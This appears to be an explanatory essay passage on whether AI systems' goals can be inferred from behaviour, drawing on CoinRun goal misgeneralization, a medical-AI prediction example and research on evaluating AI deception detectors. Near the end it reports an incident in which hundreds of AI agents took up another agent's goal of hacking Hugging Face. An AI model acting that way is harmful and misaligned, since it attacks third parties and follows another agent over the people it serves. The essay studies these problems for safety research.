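The defence was that the test needn't be limited to past behaviour. We can require that a description in terms of goals also predict what the system does in new situations. Finding such a description would require further assumptions about how the system works and what its training tends to produce. On this view, those assumptions add to the intentional stance rather than replace it.

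The objection is right that a good fit to past behaviour can't support a prediction of catastrophe without further evidence, but this is no reason to give up Dennett's definition. A stricter definition of agency wouldn't support such a prediction either, since we could be certain that something is an agent and still not know what it would do in a new situation.

This also means that some relativity is acceptable for safety. If Ann and Bert agree about everything a system would do, including in situations that haven't arisen yet, they expect the same dangers whether they call it an agent or a device. But they could still disagree about whether it is ethical to switch it off.

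A verdict that depends on the observer's computing power is more troublesome. Suppose we call a machine an agent only if we can use its goal to predict its moves. A machine that plans much better than we do might fail this test because we couldn't work out its moves, yet it could be more dangerous than one that passes. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict the result. For safety, it may be enough to call a machine an agent if we can use its goal to predict the outcome.

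### What happens when the coin moves?

A goal can fit a system's past behaviour perfectly and still fail to predict what it does next. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the program learned to get there reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often missed it and ran to the end of the level anyway.

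Before the coin moved, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the same behaviour. An observer who began by thinking them equally likely would still have thought so after a thousand levels. Suppose that, once the coin has moved, the program has a 5 per cent chance of running past it if it wants the coin and a 95 per cent chance if it wants to reach the end. If the observer then sees the program run past the coin in a single level, the second goal becomes 19 times as likely as the first.

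This supports testing goals in new situations, but the test doesn't necessarily favour "agent" over "device". The rule "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" also predicts that the program will miss the coin. One could distinguish this rule from the goal of reaching the end by building a level in which the only route to the end starts by going left.

Knowing how a system was trained can help to predict what it will do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with the coin at random places in the last fifth of the level was enough to make the program go to the coin wherever it was. An observer who knew about this training would have had a reason to expect this behavior before seeing any test level.

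Even if we know a system's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to help as many patients as possible do well. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its original patients. Then it starts treating people who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. The AI might believe either of two models of the disease, which give identical results for the original patients. The table shows the percentage of patients who do well, calculated from the paper's equations.

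| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone takes the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone takes the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B for the new patients if it believes the first model and A if it believes the second. We can't tell from its past behaviour which model it believes. Only 40 per cent of current patients already have the blood pressure that the drug would give everyone, and the data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond.

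Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients already had the improved blood pressure, and that patients who had it and did well made up 80 per cent of everyone on B but only 30 per cent of everyone on A. The remaining 10 per cent could raise A to 40 per cent at most, still below B's 80 per cent, so the AI would certainly choose B. The theorem assumes that the AI always takes the action it believes is best and is right about the effects of its choices so far. Under these assumptions, we can predict from a system's behaviour what it will do in a new situation, if that situation is similar enough to the old ones.

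We often know neither a language model's goal nor its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose basic drives we can usually guess. If we know that a dog wants food, we can work out where it believes the food is from where it goes. When we know neither the goal nor the beliefs, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which combination a model has.

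Researchers have therefore tried to combine the intentional stance with evidence from inside the system, as in the measure proposed in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* expresses doubt that such evidence will reveal goals. Its experiment used up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Another program, given a network's weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into groups and goals are hard to find in raw weights.

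A system's goals can also come from outside. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. They got this goal from another AI agent, not from a person. Anyone predicting these agents from their goals would also have had to know what other agents might tell them. The paper regards the intentional stance as an increasingly useful way to predict AI agents, but asks mathematicians for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether a system has any.

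*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* recommends that we stop attributing goals to systems and instead watch how they behave in realistic simulations with other agents. The paper acknowledges that this works only as far as the simulation resembles the real world, and that the real world will keep changing. A simulation would have revealed the problem with the CoinRun program only if somebody had thought to move the coin.
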